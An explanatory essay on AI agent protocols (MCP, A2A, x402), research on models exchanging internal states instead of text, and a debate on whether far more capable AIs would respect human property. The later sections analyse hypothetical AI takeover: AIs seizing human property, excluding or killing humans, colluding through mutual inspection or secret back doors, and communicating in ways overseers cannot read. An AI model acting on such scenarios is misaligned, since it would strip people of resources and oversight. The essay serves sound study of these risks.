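The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data. Without a shared protocol, connecting 10 AI applications to 100 services could require 1,000 separate connectors. If they all use MCP, each application and service needs only one implementation of the protocol, or 110 in total.

Suppose an assistant is looking for a hotel room in Lyon, and a hotel chain runs an MCP server, a program that lets outside agents use the chain's search tool.

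1. The assistant's software looks up the chain's domain name to find the server's numerical address. It then opens an encrypted connection, just as a browser would.
2. It prepares an HTTP request, the kind browsers use to fetch web pages, and attaches an access token. The chain issued this token through OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without revealing their password.
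3. The request contains a short text in JSON, a format for labelled data: `{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call", "params": {"name": "find_rooms", "arguments": {"city": "Lyon", "nights": 2}}}`. (A real request also has a few details such as the protocol version.)
4. The server checks the token, searches the chain's booking system and returns a list of rooms, also in JSON and with the same id.
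5. The software passes the list to the model, which reads it as text.

Only the last row of this table is new.

| Standard | What it does in the hotel search | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | Turn the chain's name into a numerical address | 1983 |
| HTTP | Carries the request and the reply | 1991 |
| TLS | Encrypts the connection and identifies the server | 1999 |
| JSON | Arranges the data as labelled text | 2001 |
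| JSON-RPC 2.0 | Names the operation and matches each reply to its request | 2010 |
| OAuth 2.0 | Shows that the guest has allowed the access | 2012 |
| MCP | Defines operations such as listing the tools and calling one | 2024 |

MCP has since moved even closer to the ordinary web. Each connection used to begin with MCP's own handshake, after which the server gave the client a session number to include in later requests. A busy service runs on many machines, so it had to send each client back to the machine that stored its session, or share session data between machines. The revision of 28 July 2026 dropped both the handshake and the session number, according to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28*. Any machine can now answer any request, as with a normal web page. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project also announced an official extension that lets servers send small interactive pages in HTML, the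 language of web pages.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets agents delegate work to one another. If the hotel chain has an agent for group bookings, the chain publishes an "agent card", a JSON file that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how callers prove their identity. The assistant reads the card and sends the agent a task. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes A2A's messages as JSON-RPC carried over HTTP, so the two protocols share most of their layers.

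Researchers had designed languages for software agents long before MCP and A2A. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) mentions KQML, from the early 1990s, and its successor FIPA ACL. MCP and A2A use neither. Wide use was a bigger advantage than being designed for agents, since companies already had web servers, security tools and programmers who understood HTTP and JSON, and few had anything that could read KQML.

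### A payment code from the early web

Web servers begin each reply with a three-digit status code, such as 404 for a missing page. The web's designers reserved code 402, "Payment Required", in the early 1990s for sites that might one day charge for access. It went almost unused because card fees made very small payments impractical and websites turned to advertising, according to BIIA's *x402 Foundation Launches Under Linux Foundation With 40 Members*.

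The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025, uses HTTP status code 402 to request payment. When an agent asks for a weather forecast, for example, the server replies with the code, a price and payment instructions. The agent authorises a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a dollar, and repeats its request with proof of the authorisation. The server checks the payment and sends the forecast. The agent doesn't need a card or an account with the weather service.

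Usage figures for x402 are unreliable. In April 2026, Genfinity (2026), a cryptocurrency news site, reported 75 million transactions worth $24.24 million in 30 days, or about 32 cents each. A typical American online card fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents would take 31 of those 32 cents, so x402 would be handling payments too small for cards. But the same article also reports 156,000 transactions a week, or about 670,000 in 30 days. The first count is more than 100 times the second, and the article does not explain the difference.

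### Adoption by late 2026

| Protocol | Publisher and date | Reported adoption |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Anthropic, November 2024 | Over 400 million downloads a month of its software kits, July 2026 |
| A2A | Google, April 2025 | More than 150 supporting organisations, April 2026 |
| x402 | Coinbase, May 2025 | 40 members of its foundation, July 2026 |

These figures come from the protocols' promoters, Anthropic (*Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026) and the Linux Foundation (*A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, 2026, and a later announcement, 2026), and are not comparable. Automated systems download the same software repeatedly, so 400 million downloads could come from far fewer users, and an organisation can support a standard without using it much. Even so, MCP is clearly the most established of the three, with downloads up fourfold in the year.

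The companies that created MCP, A2A and x402 have transferred them to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. MCP and A2A belong to its Agentic AI Foundation, and x402 has its own foundation, whose members include Visa, Mastercard and Google. Companies are more likely to adopt a standard that a competitor can't change at will.

The industry also avoided a long contest between agent protocols. IBM merged its Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in August 2025, four months after Google announced A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A few large companies could settle on one protocol quickly because nobody had yet invested much in either. MCP is also still young enough to change. PPC Land reports that advertising technology companies must rebuild their MCP servers because of the July revision. The owners of the internet's older standards could hardly impose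 such a change on everyone.

People designed all three protocols, so they show what people build for agents, not what agents would choose. An agent's owner normally decides which protocols its software supports. Agents given the same job might well have reused HTTP and JSON too, because the hotels and banks they needed to reach already used them, but nobody has tested this.

### Sending internal states instead of text

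Text is an indirect way for two language models to communicate. A model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, which it changes in a series of layers. At each layer, it also stores two more lists per token, a key and a value, in a key-value cache so that it can use earlier tokens without processing them again. To send a message, the model has to turn its final numbers into one token, feed that token back in, and repeat the process for the next one. The recipient then converts the whole text back into numbers of its own.

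Agents can lose much information when they communicate in tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the numbers a model computes to produce it take up tens of thousands of bits. In *Beyond tokens*, Liu (2026) surveys 18 methods for sending these numbers directly and points out that the numbers include the alternatives the model considered and the probability it assigned to each. But a larger message isn't necessarily more useful, and Liu warns that poorly matched numbers can harm the recipient.

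In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) connected pairs of different models. Both models read the same question. A small neural network called a fuser then converts the first model's cache into the second model's format and adds the result to the second model's own cache. A gate at each layer controls whether the fuser adds anything there. The researchers trained the fuser on 500,000 examples and left both models unchanged.

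In one pairing, the first model took 1,312 milliseconds to write an 80-token message, and the fuser took 90 milliseconds to replace it. Total time per question fell from 1,596 to 445 milliseconds. Across three pairings and four sets of questions, accuracy was 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher than with text.

Part of this gain came from training the connection rather than from information from the other model. On a set of science questions, the receiving model scored 49.5% with text from the other model and 54.5% with the other model's cache. When the researchers used a trained fuser to connect the receiving model to a copy of itself, it still scored 52.5%. The fuser was also large relative to the receiving model, with 478 million trained parameters compared with the model's 596 million.

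A month later, *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, which needs no training because every agent is a copy of the same model. An agent feeds its final numbers back in as the next input, after a fixed adjustment that makes them resemble normal input. It does this for up to 80 steps without choosing any tokens. The next agent places the first one's entire cache in front of its own and continues, and only the last agent writes text.

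The paper's headline figure is accuracy up to 14.6% higher, but this compares a team of agents with a single model. Compared with the same team using text, the average gain was 2.8% when the agents worked in sequence and 4.6% when several specialists reported to a summariser. The gain in speed was larger, at about four times on average.

### Later tests of these methods

Studies in 2026 found that LatentMAS works better on some models than on others. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with text and with a new method, also called StateBridge, in which the sender writes its message as usual but passes on the numbers behind the last 64 tokens instead of the tokens themselves. A calculation first rotates and shrinks these numbers, which in one model were about 140 times too large, so that they resemble the recipient's normal input. The table shows the average score on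 five sets of problems, with all agents in a team using the same model.

| Model | Text | LatentMAS | StateBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| OLMo3-7B-Think | 73.9 | 55.1 | 76.7 |

LatentMAS performed slightly better than text on a Qwen model, from the family its developers had mainly used, and much worse on OLMo. StateBridge beat text on both, but it loses most of the time saving because the sender still has to write its message first.

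A better score doesn't prove that the agents communicated, either. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) replaced the internal message in LatentMAS with one from a different problem. On competition mathematics problems, the correct message raised a small model's accuracy by 15 percentage points, and the wrong one still raised it by 8.3. With a larger model, the gains were 10 points and 8.1 points. The extra numbers may just have changed how the model approached its answer. Zhang and Emu tested only 60 problems on the small model and 40 on the larger one, so it is uncertain exactly how much of the gain came from the message's content.

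The best evidence of real communication comes from a test in which the recipient never saw the question. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters between three sizes of Qwen3 and had one model answer school mathematics problems that it could access only through another model's converted cache. The recipient answered 82% to 91% correctly, depending on the pair, compared with 19% to 57% when the other model described the problem in text.

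Results were weaker between models from different companies. With a Mistral model sending to a Qwen model, the cache did better than text on the three kinds of question used to train the adapter but worse on three others.

### Why models need a match or a translator

Two copies of a model can read each other's caches because the same number means the same thing in both. Separately trained models differ in the number of layers, the length of their lists of numbers and how they split text into tokens, and even when the dimensions match, the numbers have different meanings. *XBridge* (2026) identifies names as a particular difficulty because the recipient has to recover its own tokens for every person or place the sender has read about.

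Chen and colleagues had to train a separate adapter for each direction between each pair of models. Three models need 6 adapters, 10 need 90 and 100 need 9,900. A new version of one model can make all of its adapters out of date. Liu suggests a common format as a possible solution. Each model would then need one translator into the format and one out of it, so 100 models would need 200. But the owners of all the models would still have to agree on a standard, and text already works with every model.

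Internal states are also bulky. The cache of Qwen3-4B takes about 147 kilobytes per token, so a 1,000-token document takes up 147 megabytes, compared with about 4 kilobytes as text. Sending the cache over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 1.2 seconds, which can cancel out the time saved. This matters much less within one computer or data centre. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents can send only part of the cache and perform nearly as well.

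### GibberLink and conventions that agents formed

In February 2025, a video spread widely in which two AI voice agents on a phone call discovered that they were both AIs and switched from spoken English to rapid beeps. The programmers Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko had built the demonstration, called GibberLink, and had instructed the agents to switch when they recognised another AI. The beeps came from ggwave, an existing program that sends text as sound, and the text was ordinary English. Many viewers mistakenly believed that the agents had invented a secret language.

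Agents can, however, settle on a shared convention without anyone choosing it for them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes an experiment in which groups of 24 agents played a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents picked one of ten letters each, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points if they differed. Each agent remembered its last five turns, and the researchers did not tell it that it belonged to a group.

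With each of the four models tested, the whole group of agents settled on a single letter, and with three of the models this happened within about 15 rounds per agent. Groups of 200 also agreed. In a version with two letters, agents almost always repeated a letter after a first success and switched after a first failure, which is enough to explain how agreement can spread.

Once a group had agreed on a letter, it kept using it. The researchers then added agents that always used a different letter, and if there were enough of them, the rest of the group switched. The number needed depended on the model and the letter. This resembles the tipping point in the earlier example of 1,000 agents, where the rest follow once 350 have moved.

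The letters were equally good, but groups chose some of them more often than others. This sometimes happened even when individual agents had no measurable preference at the start, because their later choices depended on the letters as well as the scores. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) summarises a follow-up by Flint and colleagues, which found that the bias grows with group size. Above a certain size, every group that agrees chooses the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

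In Arthur's model, people have different tastes, and the order in which they arrive can decide which technology wins. A large population of agents built on one AI model may lack this element of chance, because they all share the same slight bias. Their choice of standard could then be predictable without being better.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* objects that the game rewards agents for matching, so it shows that they can maintain a convention when they have a reason to, but not which conventions they would form for their own purposes. The agents also picked from a list people gave them. No option was better than the others, and none was already in use outside the game. The study therefore can't show whether agents would abandon an inherited standard for a better one.

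In a system called LMAC, a language model comes closer to devising a protocol. According to *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), the model receives a description of a task and of what each agent can observe. It then designs messages that let the agents work out the full situation, and revises the design so that they do this more accurately. For warehouse robots, for example, the messages might give each robot's position and any blocked aisles. But people set the goal, and all the agents that use the protocol belong to one system.

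### Shared owners and strangers

A company that runs thousands of copies of one model could replace text between them in a single update, because it controls both ends, as some companies do in web encryption, and the copies need no translator. The fourfold speed-up would be very valuable at that scale. But the company also has a reason to keep text, because its staff can read the messages to find mistakes or signs that the agents are doing something they shouldn't. Liu describes text as a record for auditors and a tool for finding faults, and recommends sending a short readable message with internal states where people need to check them.

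Agents with no prior connection have much less freedom in how they communicate. An assistant booking a room in Lyon has no information about which model the hotel's agent uses. If it is a commercial model, its owner probably doesn't let outsiders read or insert internal states, and the experiments described here all used models whose weights anyone can download. The hotel would also take a risk by loading an unfamiliar agent's internal states into its own, since nobody could read them first. Plain text and JSON are the obvious formats for both sides to choose without prior agreement.

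Private codes are also a disadvantage when agents work with unfamiliar partners. In a 2025 experiment by Toquebiau and colleagues, also described in *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture*, agents that had learned to describe their observations in human language cooperated better with new partners than agents that had developed their own codes.

Cheap translation helps strangers work together, but it also lets each of them keep its existing system. An MCP server is often an adapter. The hotel chain can put one in front of a 1990s booking system, and agents will be able to search for rooms without any change to the system behind it. As with the railway adapters, this reduces the pressure to replace the old system. If agents can write a connector in minutes, there is also less reason to create a new shared protocol. At $1 each, the 1,000 connectors in the MCP example would cost only $1,000,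 although someone would still have to test and maintain them.

Agents with no prior contact could still switch to a better format during a conversation. The first stable version of A2A, from March 2026, lets agents negotiate which version of the protocol to use, much as a browser and a server negotiate their encryption. Two agents that detected they were copies of the same model could, in principle, agree to exchange caches from then on. They would still need a standard that both already supported to reach that agreement.

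## Property law and the forecast that AIs would keep inherited systems

Two agents that have never dealt with each other can fall back on plain text because each expects the other to understand it. People rely on property law in a similar way. A buyer and a seller who are strangers already agree on what it means to own a house, so they don't have to work it out for each sale. Several writers expect AIs to keep this system even after AIs become far more capable than people, and some of these writers hope it would protect human owners.

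### Why shared practices can outlast single systems

The economist Robin Hanson has made the broadest forecast that inherited systems will last. In *Entrenchit Happens*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he listed practices that almost everyone shares although countless alternatives are possible, including the genetic code, the axioms of mathematics, the common features of legal and financial systems, and computer languages and architectures. He thinks such practices persist because they are "just too much trouble to change". People often replace small systems, but most attempts to replace a worldwide set of interlocking practices fail. Hanson concluded that familiar styles of software "really could continue to dominate for long into the future".

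The genetic code fits this explanation well, since a cell that changed it would misread most of its own genes. Mathematics fits less well because, as a commenter on the post pointed out, mathematicians can carry results from one set of axioms to another, which makes switching easy. If they keep the same axioms anyway, it may be because they see little to gain from the alternatives, like typists who ignore Dvorak.

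Another of Hanson's views seems to point the other way. He began the same post by observing that most artificial systems degrade until people replace them. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he explained that complex systems such as software, firms and legal systems decay as they adapt. A mechanic can keep a car going almost indefinitely by replacing worn parts, but a large program that programmers have adapted many times rarely separates into parts so neatly, and each change makes the next one harder. Programmers can slow this decay by reorganising the code, but Hanson says those who claim to have stopped it mostly work on systems that are small and simple, face stable conditions or receive enormous effort.

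The two views are compatible because a practice can pass from one system to its successor. For example, a company can discard an aging program and keep its file format. Suppose a company replaces each of its programs every ten years, and 95% of the replacements keep the old format. After 60 years, none of the original programs remain, but the format has survived all six replacements in about 74% (0.95⁶) of cases.

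AI agents could speed up this turnover by making programs easier to rebuild, which would give a standard many more chances to disappear. If they replaced every program once a year and kept the format 95% of the time, only about 5% (0.95⁶⁰) of the programs would have kept it after 60 years. For 94% to keep it, agents would have to retain the format in 99.9% of replacements. They would have good reason to do so mainly where outside partners rely on the format.

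Property law also has some parts that last and others that change. Hanson lists legal systems among the things that decay, and he wonders whether law and regulation need a major overhaul. Individual rules have changed greatly. Roman law, for example, let people own slaves. The general practice of protecting owners has lasted much longer than any particular rule about who can own property.

### Hanson's exception for unfamiliar machines

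Hanson was less confident about continuity when he considered what kind of machine would replace people. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), he compared conventional robots, including AI software, with brain emulations, which are computer models made from scans of individual human brains. Emulations would have human memories and habits, so they could move into existing jobs, firms and cities without much disruption.

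Conventional robots might also take over existing jobs one at a time, but their costs and strengths could differ so much from people's that other ways of organising work would be more efficient. Hanson therefore thought that a direct change from people to conventional robots would be "more jarring", and that existing social arrangements would more likely be "replaced wholesale". If emulations came first and conventional robots replaced them later, more of today's institutions would survive.

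Hanson expected brain emulations within about a century. He thought conventional AI would take two to four centuries to match people in most fields, because experts told him they had seen only 5% to 10% of the necessary progress in the previous 20 years. But nobody has yet emulated a human brain, while AI agents already rewrite whole programs in hours. By Hanson's reasoning, this makes AIs more likely to replace human arrangements wholesale.

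Language models differ somewhat from the conventional robots he had in mind because they learned from human writing, so an agent can read the same manual and answer the same emails as the clerk it replaces. But they also differ from people in ways that could make existing arrangements wasteful. For example, a thousand copies of one model don't need job interviews and may not need separate departments with their own budgets.

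Hanson's best guess was that a society of conventional robots would be organised like today's largest software systems. If so, message formats and programming languages may be more likely to survive than courts and property law, because the robots would inherit more from software than from human society.

### Law as protection for the retired

Hanson had already argued that humans should rely on law for their safety. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), another Overcoming Bias post, he compared a future with very capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. A retiree has few skills to offer and needs neighbours to respect other people's savings, but not to share the retiree's values. Hanson thought humans could prosper if robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans.

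The next day he explained why robots might not leave people out. *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* quotes an example from an essay he wrote in 1994. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but then the blond people might be next week's victims, and nobody could be sure where it would stop. Organising the first attack is hard, and it makes later attacks easier, so even the attackers have more to fear afterwards. Groups that mix with the rest of society are especially hard to attack, because they hear about the plan early and can retaliate or propose a different victim.

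Hanson set two conditions, that robots stay well integrated into human society and that they gain power gradually and peacefully, respecting the law at each step.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, an essay whose author at first doubted Hanson's argument, sets out the simplest case for theft. Creatures able to take humans' property would do so if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of what the humans might produce with it. Hanson adds another cost, the damage to everyone's confidence in the law.

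Suppose AIs own 90% of all wealth and humans, who produce nothing, own the other 10%. If the AIs seize everything, they end up poorer only if the damage shrinks total wealth by more than 10%. If humans owned just 1%, a loss of more than 1% would be enough. As the human share falls, the AIs have less to gain from theft, so a smaller disruption is enough to leave them worse off. But if the AIs are sure that nobody else's property will ever be seized, there may be no disruption at all.

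### Assadi's focal-point argument

Guive Assadi, who works for the AI company Mechanize, has developed this idea furthest, in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi proposes letting AIs earn wages and own property, so that they would have something to lose if the property system collapsed. Assadi's argument that they would then leave human property alone has three premises.

1. Secure property is a focal point. People respect it because they expect others to, and a complex economy can't function without it.
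2. If AIs seized human property, each AI would have reason to fear for its own, and for the property of those it trades with.
3. Moving to a different focal point, such as property for AIs only, would cost the AIs more than they would gain.

If all three are true, even AIs that don't care about humans would respect human property. Assadi compares people's position with that of Alaska, whose private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution, defeat Alaska in a war and divide up its wealth. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that no other state would feel safe afterwards.

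As evidence for the first premise, Assadi cites the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish private industry and trade between 1918 and 1921. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview by Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the figures exaggerate the policy's effect. The figures are also weak evidence for the second premise, because the Bolsheviks took factories and crops from the people who were running the economy, whereas Assadi is concerned with owners who no longer do any work.

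Assadi also notes that hunter-gatherers have very little private property and sometimes kill skilled hunters who refuse to share. Assadi attributes property to the problem of coordinating large numbers of strangers, rather than simply to human instinct. A large population of AIs would also face this problem, even though they might not share a human instinct for property.

### The conditions for Assadi's third premise

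Assadi considers three other focal points that AIs might prefer. In the first, a single superintelligent AI owns everything. Such an AI would not need to coordinate with others, so it could take human property without worrying about the precedent. Assadi's argument therefore requires AI to develop gradually.

Assadi used a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth to judge whether AI that does its own research would improve faster and faster. The key number, r, is how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates, and if it is below 1, progress fizzles out. Assadi thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that r had been above 1 in recent years. But an AI improving that quickly would have to rely on its existing chips and generate its own data, so Assadi put the chance of such an explosion at only 5% to 10%.

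Assadi also expected a long period of cooperation because AI abilities were so uneven. The best models of late 2025 could solve olympiad problems but struggled to book a flight. Such gaps can close quickly, as the one in COBOL translation did during 2026. The faster they close, the less time AIs will depend on human institutions.

The second alternative is property only for AIs that are exceptionally good at coordinating. If AIs could act together perfectly, they would have no use for rules that solve coordination problems. Assadi thinks perfect coordination is unlikely because even fully rational parties hide information from each other and can't always bind themselves to keep a promise. Two AIs might jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but one of them could secretly give it a back door.

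Under the third alternative, all AIs and no humans would have property. Assadi doubts that AIs would divide the world into AIs and humans if different kinds of AI worked alongside people in many organisations. But denying AIs rights would give them a common grievance, and slave revolts have sometimes ended in the massacre of free people. That risk is one reason Assadi wants AIs to have property. The proposal is for future AIs with lasting goals. Today's agents own nothing, so they don't yet have the stake in the system that the argument requires.

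### Salib and Goldstein's argument from trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also propose that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They expect peace to come from trade rather than from fear of a bad precedent.

Their model begins with humans and AIs each choosing whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, both get 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

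With enforceable contracts, the two sides can also trade, and each gains 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has 5,001, more than the 5,000 a successful attack would bring. Salib and Goldstein chose these numbers only as an illustration, and they ignored the possibility that AIs value early gains more than later ones. They say that accounting for this would generally just mean more exchanges, but if each exchange is worth 0.06% less than the one before, the total never exceeds 5,000 (3 ÷ 0.0006), however long the trade lasts. With one exchange a day, AIs would have to discount the future by less than about 20% a year for trade to be worth more than an attack.

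The AIs also have to want something from people. Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs might, even if they could do every job better than people. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it because she can earn $500 in that time. In the same way, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers, since people don't use chips to think.

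The outcome is very different if the AI is short of energy. People need energy to live, so employing them would use up the resource the AI values most. The AI would do better to take over the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein accept that private law rights stop protecting people once their labour has no value to AIs.

Assadi's argument is meant to work even then, because people could live entirely on their investments.

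| | Why AIs would respect human property | Must AIs want human labour? | When the argument fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | An attack on one group makes the next attack easier | No | AIs live apart from people or gain power suddenly |
| Salib and Goldstein | Repeated trade is worth more than an attack | Yes | Human labour loses its value |
| Assadi | A seizure would weaken confidence in all property | No | One AI dominates, or AIs coordinate almost perfectly |

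### Property rules for AIs only

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would be fatal to humanity. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the book's online supplement, they explain why they don't think property law would prevent this. They doubt that there would be many rival AIs, since one might dominate the others or several might merge. They add that even a society of AIs with secure property could exclude humans.

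Two AIs could agree to leave each other's belongings alone. If one of them then took something from a human, the other would have no more reason to consider it a thief than people have to consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey them. They can't predict how the arrangement would end, but they are confident that the humans would soon be in charge.

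Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs may have ways of trusting each other that humans can't use. AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. People couldn't take part because they couldn't tell an honest design from one meant to cheat them. Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. This fairly describes current models. Even passing a message between different models' internal states takes a trained translator, and checking another model's intentions is harder. But Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about much more capable AIs, which could also design their successors to be easier to inspect.

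Their main objection holds even without this technology, because a standard can survive while some of its users are excluded. A railway can close a branch line without changing the gauge of its other lines. Suppose ten of the 1,000 agents in the earlier example were people. An agent that abandoned the shared standard would lose connections worth 9.99. If it kept the standard and cut off the ten people, it would lose 0.1, or nothing if those people were no longer useful to it. Lock-in therefore protects the standard about 100 times as strongly as it protects those ten users.

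American property law has excluded people in this way before. In the 1830s, the United States took the Cherokees' land in the South-East and forced them west, despite having signed treaties with them. Assadi calls this irrational as well as unjust, because other tribes became less willing to negotiate and the wars that followed were more costly. Assadi is right about these consequences, but they came mostly from people outside the settlers' property system. The settlers had little reason to fear that the government would take their own farms next, and American property law stayed in force.

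Assadi has to answer that property differs from a railway gauge or a message format because taking one owner's property might make the other owners feel less secure, depending on why they think it was taken. Removing one user from a message format doesn't have that effect on the other users.

### Whether weaker AIs would see humans as a precedent

In Assadi's example, humans are the least capable group, followed by A, B and C AIs in rising order of ability. The A AIs would object to a seizure of human property because they could be next. Filan objected that there is an obvious line between A AIs, which still do useful work, and humans, who don't. Assadi answered that the A AIs will also become obsolete one day and will want to keep what they have saved, so a rule that only workers may own things would be bad for them too.

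This argument works best if AIs take human property because humans are useless. If they take it because humans are biological, even the weakest AI can be sure that the rule will never apply to it. AIs planning a seizure would therefore have good reason to say they were doing it because humans are biological. Assadi replies that mixed organisations would make the division between humans and AIs less natural, but AIs could still tell human shareholders from AI ones.

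AIs might also be upgraded instead of becoming obsolete, which would give them less reason to identify with retired humans. Assadi asks why people couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thinks AIs would be easier to upgrade because their makers can design them for it.

Filan then imagined a group of top AIs that do 60% of the work and will never become obsolete, while weaker AIs do the other 40%. Assadi suggested that the weaker AIs might respond to a seizure by striking or demanding higher wages, and the top group could then lose more than it gained. Filan pointed out that the top AIs could take the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy those computers, and that an efficient economy would probably still need small models for simple jobs.

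Another danger is that one AI breaks the rules even though most have no reason to. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property, and that others might follow once one did. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least one does so is about 39% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰), and with 500 it is about 92%. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and hoped that AIs would police each other. Having many separate AIs supports Assadi's argument by making it harder for them to conspire, but it also raises the chance that one seizes property and others follow.

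Assadi also addresses Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with animals, arguing that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that ants can't understand an offer. An ice cream seller on a beach doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure, but both can use the same basic property rules, and Amazon doesn't take the seller's ice cream. However, police and courts protect the seller, and Amazon couldn't easily overpower them, while the most capable AIs might be able to.

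Filan objected that animals have some understanding of not wanting to die, and people kill them anyway. If fear of setting a precedent were a strong motive, people who expect powerful AI might avoid eating meat in the hope that AIs would treat humans equally well. Filan's impression is that people who work on AI risk are more likely to be vegetarian, but that most still eat meat. Assadi answered that animals don't respect such a rule among themselves, and that AIs would think about their successors far more than most people do.

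Assadi accepts that total dispossession has happened. British settlers in Tasmania killed much of the Aboriginal population in the early nineteenth century and moved most of the survivors to a small island. Assadi attributes this partly to an enormous technological gap and partly to the lack of a shared property system. Elsewhere, conquerors often left existing owners in place because it made a country easier to run. Some Indian royal houses, for example, kept their lands throughout British rule. Assadi sees the important difference as being that AIs that develop within human society would start with shared property law.

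Assadi put the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement at 5% to 10% with property rights, and perhaps twice as high without them. Assadi attributed most of the remaining risk to one AI, or a tightly coordinated group, overtaking the rest of the world so fast that it doesn't need anyone else's property to be secure.

### Institutions that survive without human influence

Humans could also keep their legal rights but lose most of what those rights are for. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. People influence these institutions visibly by voting and shopping, and less visibly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century,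 and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AIs did the work, people would lose most of this influence even if no one seized power.

In such a country, elections might continue while politicians relied on AIs to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. AIs might also draft and interpret laws so complex that people couldn't use the courts without an AI's help. In software terms, the interface would stay the same while AIs replaced the implementation. A bank can do this without harming its customers, but the people inside a government provide much of the public's protection, because a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd and an official can bend a rule that would ruin somebody.

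Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be similar. The comparison isn't conclusive, since Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, and a highly automated state might not.

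Property rights wouldn't prevent this loss of influence, and they might not even keep people fed. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, and a worse one in which AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a retired couple keeps everything they own and their investment income doubles, but AI companies push the price of food and heating up fourfold. The couple can now buy only half as much food and heating as before.

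Governments can also reduce the value of ownership by legal means. Salib and Goldstein mention that a human government might tax AIs so heavily that their property rights became meaningless. A government that depended on AIs could do the same to people and present it as an ordinary tax change. This would alarm other owners much less than open confiscation, so they would be less likely to oppose it for fear of being next.

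*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. Unrest or economic collapse could interrupt that progress. People would have the best chance of changing course while companies and governments still needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues warn, however, that using the state to protect people's incomes could make them more dependent on it. If most people lived on payments from taxed AI profits, they would rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes.
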